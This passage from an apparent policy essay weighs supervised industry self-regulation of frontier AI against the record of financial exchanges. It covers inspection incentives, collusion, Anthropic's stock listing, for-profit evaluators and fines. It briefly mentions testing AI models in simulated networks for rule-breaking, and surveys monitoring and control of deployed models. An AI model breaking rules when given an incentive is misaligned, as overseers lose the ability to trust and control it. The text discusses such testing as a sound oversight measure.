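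|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | $0 | $1.60 | 67% |
| 50% | 0% | $0 | $1.60 | 67% |
| 25% | 0% | $1.00 | $1.60 | 67% |
| 10% | 0% | $1.60 | $1.60 | 0% or 67% |
| 0% | 0% | $2.00 | $1.60 | 0% |

Once customers bear half the loss or less, they have no reason to leave even if every broker cheats, so the mutual exchange stops inspecting. The for-profit exchange keeps inspecting below that point, because it can still charge customers for the part of the loss that it prevents. When strangers bear the whole loss, inspections cost 40 cents and earn nothing, so neither kind of owner pays for them.

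AI developers' incentives could be worse than those in the bottom row. A developer that skips a safety test can release its model sooner or charge less for it, so its customers may benefit. A strict safety body would then drive customers away.

The closest financial parallel is a banking crisis, which hurts people who never dealt with the banks that caused it. Gould and Van Loo (2025) compare the risks of AI with those of financial crises and argue that both call for regulation long before the harm appears. *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law review article written after the 2008 crisis, proposed making the financial industry responsible for protecting the public from such crises. It described this as a fundamentally new kind of self-regulation, so the record of older kinds offers little evidence that it would work.

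The motive would have to come from something other than customers' choices, and liability might supply it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October. It could therefore compensate the victims of a large accident. But Thomas points out that a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, and would therefore discount the risk of one. Insurance would not cover the shortfall, since the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million.

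Fear for the industry's reputation could also motivate companies to regulate themselves. The US nuclear industry set up a self-regulatory body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Thomas notes that a government commission also monitors the industry closely. The nuclear case suggests that competitors can police risks to people outside their industry, but these competitors began after an accident and under a strong government regulator.

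### What an inspector can find

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people. CME Group's futures exchanges usually issue more than a hundred disciplinary notices a year. With that many cases, staff can learn what a breach looks like and check whether a new alert catches more breaches.

A body that watched for AI catastrophes would have almost no cases to learn from, and a clean record would be weak evidence that it was doing its job. Suppose a dozen developers each release four major models a year and none causes a disaster. After one year, the 48 safe releases would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 6 percent per release. After ten years, they would rule out a risk above about 0.6 percent, which is still far too high if the harm is a pandemic.

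The body would instead have to enforce rules about testing, security and reporting. The record of exchanges' listing departments shows that such rules are easiest to enforce when anyone can see a breach. Most of the notices that Min and Jin counted were for visible breaches, such as a late financial report. An AI body would probably also act mainly on missing documents and late test results, and much less on badly designed tests.

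AI bodies also differ from exchanges in where the evidence is held. An exchange's own computers record every order, but an AI developer holds its own training data, test results and logs of internal use.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they are in use. Commercial providers already had the basic technology for fifteen of them, but these count as ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium technical ability. An AI inspector may therefore depend on the honesty of the company it inspects, whereas an inspection in Reiffen and Robe's model always uncovers the truth.

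Inspectors could also miss a model altogether. Thomas's threshold for membership is 10^26 training operations. Ansari explains that a model trained with only 10^24 might reach the same capability if it used more compute per query, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best.

AI inspectors have one advantage over exchanges because they can test for misconduct in simulations. They can put a model in a simulated company network, give it an incentive to break a rule, and repeat the test thousands of times. An exchange cannot rerun a trading day to see which brokers would have cheated. Such tests could reveal the small failures that real use does not, if developers have to share the results.

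### A dozen members

Thomas sees an advantage in having perhaps a dozen members, since a fraudster like Bernard Madoff could hide among FINRA's thousands.

The exchange cases give this argument little support. The NYSE had only seven specialist firms to watch by the end of the trading-ahead scandal, and the NASD had received several warnings about Allen Stanford. In both cases the staff had enough evidence to investigate but did not pursue it properly, and having fewer members to oversee would not have changed that.

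Thomas also expects competitors to support enforcement. In his July article, he writes that "members want their rivals scrutinized", because each rule costs some developers more than others. A small membership strengthens this motive. Suppose suspending a model costs its developer $600 million in sales, and the other developers split those sales equally. If there are four developers, each of the other three gains $200 million, compared with about $200,000 each if there are 3,000 developers.

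But suppose all four developers have broken the same rule. If each is suspended once, it gains $200 million from each of the other three suspensions and loses $600 million from its own. The gains and losses cancel out, but each developer still has legal bills and the industry has a worse reputation, so all four would do better not to report each other. A developer profits from reporting only if it breaks the rule less often than its competitors.

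Nasdaq's dealers complained readily about firms whose heavy use of the small-order system cost them money. But they pressured colleagues who broke the quoting convention, because wide spreads benefited them all. AI developers would probably behave similarly, reporting a competitor's unusual breach but staying silent about shortcuts that most of them take. Reduced testing could become one such shortcut. According to Thomas, competition has already led OpenAI to spend less time on testing before release.

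Retaliation is also easier in a small group. Some Nasdaq dealers refused to trade with others who narrowed spreads. AI companies share suppliers, customers and sometimes owners. Thomas wants a majority of independent directors, partly to prevent developers with stakes in one another from voting as a bloc. He also wants companies to lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. That would give the body current expertise, but the staff would then return to companies governed by the rules they had written.

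Antitrust law makes it harder to decide how much AI companies should cooperate. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, which argues that limits on federal agencies will make industry self-regulation more important, treats antitrust law as the main constraint on cooperation between competitors. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety cooperation from it. However, the Department of Justice used antitrust law against 24 Nasdaq dealers after their self-regulator had failed to act, so a broad exemption could remove a useful check. A narrow exemption is hard to write because an agreement to delay new models looks much the same whether its purpose is safety or profit.

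### Developers that sell shares

An industry safety consortium cannot demutualize the way an exchange did. The Frontier Model Forum has no seats that members could convert into shares and no trading fees that could become profits. However, the ownership of its member companies can change, as Anthropic's is about to.

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and list them on Nasdaq. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five main classes of stock, which separate control of the company from a claim on its profits.

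| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
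| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' income against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Outside shareholders could not replace the board or vote for faster releases, so they would have much less power than the shareholders in Reiffen and Robe's model, whose income is the exchange's only goal.

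Mowshowitz is less confident in the trust. He thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He also reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do.

Anthropic can face commercial pressure without any shareholder casting a vote. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026) reports that the company has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would need almost 12 years to bring in $800 billion. Revenue had grown 45 percent in three months, so it may reach that total much sooner, but only if it keeps selling better models. A long pause would put those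 payments at risk, whoever controlled the board.

The order of events also suggests that competition matters more than a stock listing. Anthropic gave up its safety guarantee early in 2026, months before it filed to go public. Similarly, the NYSE reformed its board before it had shareholders, and it lost most of its trading for reasons that had little to do with shareholders. If Anthropic spends less time on testing after it lists, that alone would not show that its new shareholders were the cause.

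ASX could put shareholders' returns ahead of maintaining its systems for years partly because it faced little competition. An AI developer that let its products deteriorate would quickly lose customers, so it is more likely to cut spending on safety work that customers do not notice.

A listing brings new disclosure duties. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic tells investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that misleads its shareholders about such risks can face lawsuits. But these duties protect investors, and warning them accurately does not make a model safer for the public. Nasdaq's own rules may add little, because Anthropic expects to count as a "controlled company", a category that Min and Jin found is exempt from most board requirements.

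### Evaluators that compete for clients

A profit-seeking regulator could still emerge if developers had to hire private companies to inspect them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed such a system, in which governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from a private regulator with technical knowledge that legislators lack. Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI, though the proposal warned that relying too much on self-regulation would leave AI companies unaccountable to the public.

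Reiffen and Robe's result does not apply to these evaluators, even though they, like the exchange in that result, inspect for profit. An exchange collects its fee from the customers it protects, so it can charge more when it inspects more. An evaluator, by contrast, would charge the developer, while the public would benefit from the inspection. It would resemble an exchange competing for listings, or the credit-rating firms to which Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI regulator.

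The small number of clients makes this worse. An evaluator with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income when one leaves. If a critical report raises the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points, the evaluator's expected loss is 5 percent of its income, compared with 0.05 percent for an evaluator with 400 equal clients.

A strict evaluator might still do well if someone other than the developer valued its approval. Mahoney made this argument about exchanges, since a listing is worth little if investors do not trust the exchange. Insurers, large business customers and government buyers could insist on a respected evaluator. But they would do so mainly for risks they would have to pay for, which again leaves out most harm to strangers.

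The government could also withdraw a careless evaluator's license. Thomas objects that to find out which evaluators are careless, the government would have to repeat much of their work. Checking a sample would take less work, and the SEC already checks a small share of FINRA's examinations.

*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favors independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. Separating standard-setting from auditing would stop auditors from offering weaker standards to attract clients. They could still apply the same standard more leniently, just as an exchange can relax enforcement of its listing rules without changing them.

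The evaluators with the most access today are not a test of this prediction. METR, whose staff work inside Anthropic, is a non-profit. But if the law required every developer to hire an evaluator, demand would probably outgrow the few non-profits, and companies would enter the market.

### Delisting a company and blocking a model

Exchanges rarely delist a company for breaking their governance rules, partly because delisting hurts the shareholders the rules protect. Delisting can also be slow. Nasdaq took sixteen months to remove USA Technologies.

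Withdrawing a model already in use would cause similar problems. Businesses that had built products on it would suffer for a breach they did not commit, and would ask the regulator to relent. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in June, informal negotiations soon ended the restriction. Blocking a model before its release is easier because nobody depends on it yet. A regulator with both powers would therefore probably delay new models more often than it withdrew existing ones.

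But a mistake before release would be more serious than an exchange's mistake. A delisted company's shares can return to the exchange, and investors can sometimes recover their losses in court. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and no regulator can recall the copies. A process as slow as Nasdaq's could not stop a release planned for the following month.

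Exchanges discipline people more readily when they have moderate penalties. CME Group can impose fines and temporary bans, and has often used both. The listing departments had almost nothing between a public reprimand and expulsion. The exchanges' experience therefore gives some support to Thomas's proposal for extra tests, closer monitoring and fines.

The fines would have to be much larger than FINRA's. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $183 million a day. If a new model would bring in a tenth of that, a 30-day delay for testing would cost about $550 million in sales. Suppose a developer caught skipping the test loses those sales and also pays a fine. In Reiffen and Robe's model, a $57 million fine, the size of FINRA's 2021 penalty against Robinhood, would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were at least 91 percent. With a $5 billion fine, a 10 percent chance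 would be enough. The estimate overstates the cost of a delay by using revenue instead of profit, but understates it by ignoring customers who would switch to a competitor for good.

### The best case for a self-regulator

The best case assumes that developers want to avoid something worse than a self-regulator, and that a law can make use of this. It does not require them to want to protect the public. If the supervisor can write its own rule whenever the industry's is inadequate, developers have a reason to write a good one first. Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment supports the basic idea, since many pairs of players reached the outcome in which the self-regulator inspected strictly to keep the agency out.

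Compulsory membership would also reduce the pressure that led Anthropic to weaken its commitments. A developer loses less by spending a month on tests if its competitors must do the same. Compulsory membership therefore addresses the free-rider problem in a way that no voluntary consortium can, regardless of who owns the developers.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and freedom from slow procedures. But Congress has repeatedly given such advantages to self-regulators in finance, energy and other fields, and it does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year. A private board would also be harder for a president to control. The Washington Examiner article adds that frontier AI "moves on a different clock" from federal rulemaking.

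All of this depends on a capable supervisor. In the theoretical model, a self-regulator ignores an agency whose inspections are too expensive or that cannot tell whether the industry keeps its promises. The main argument for a self-regulator fails unless an agency can test AI models for itself.

### The best case against

In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, a Roosevelt Institute essay, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulators could be one piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing". He warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

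Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI than among brokers, because a company that can spend billions on computing can also afford to comply with rules. That reasoning applies only to the cost of compliance. Established developers could also favor rules that suit how they work, such as strict limits on models with public weights, which some of their competitors release. Steele's concern about investors also remains even if no new company wants to enter, because the existing companies could still write rules that were too weak.

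As the Cato Institute article describes, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 only after gaps in the self-regulators' work had become clear. The later reforms at the NASD and the NYSE also followed scandals, after investors or members had lost money.

Exchanges were corrected after scandals over several decades, and investors survived the process. Supporters can cite this history as proof that supervised self-regulation improves, and Thomas says that an AI body could learn from finance's scandals without repeating them. But many of the mistakes will be new, because nobody has yet run a regulator for frontier AI. Thomas also argues that AI could cause irreversible harm. If he is right, the public cannot rely on the process of reform after scandal that repaired the exchanges.

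Some critics reject self-regulation altogether. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, has said that "self-regulation is not viable" for technology companies, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025, the *Washington Examiner* published a case for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

The exchange record supports Steele's narrower position better than it supports abolition. CME's disciplinary cases show that a private body can punish its own customers for breaches it can see. The record contains no example of an exchange reliably protecting strangers from a rare disaster. Private experts could therefore write tests and inspect developers, but a public agency accountable to the people at risk should decide whether developers may release a dangerous model.

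### Forecasts

Most of these forecasts apply only if governments or developers create the body in question. The numerical limits are judgments, chosen so that an outsider could check them.

| Forecast | Sign that would support it | Sign that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An industry-funded body will protect developers' customers better than outsiders | Most of its first 20 published cases concern faulty products, lost data or broken promises to users | At least half concern biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks to other people |
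| It will mainly enforce rules that are easy to check | More than two-thirds of its findings concern missing documents or late tests | Most findings come from tests that its own staff designed |
| Developers will report a competitor's unusual breach but not a shortcut they share | Employees, journalists or government testers are the first to reveal industry-wide shortcuts | A developer reports a practice that it also followed |
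| Competition will affect safety testing more than a stock listing does | Anthropic's testing periods shorten when competitors release new models, both before and after it lists | They shorten after it lists, although competitors have not sped up |
| For-profit evaluators will go easy on the developers that pay them | Developers often change evaluators after a critical report | The strictest evaluators gain clients |
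| A regulator will delay new models more often than it withdraws models in use | In its first three years, delays outnumber withdrawals by at least three to one | Withdrawals are as common as delays |
| A voluntary consortium will not punish its members | The Frontier Model Forum reaches the end of 2028 without publicly censuring or expelling one | It censures or expels a member for breaking its own safety policy |
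| A supervisor that can test models itself will get stricter rules from the industry | The self-regulator tightens its rules before the supervisor's deadlines | The supervisor has to write most of the important rules |
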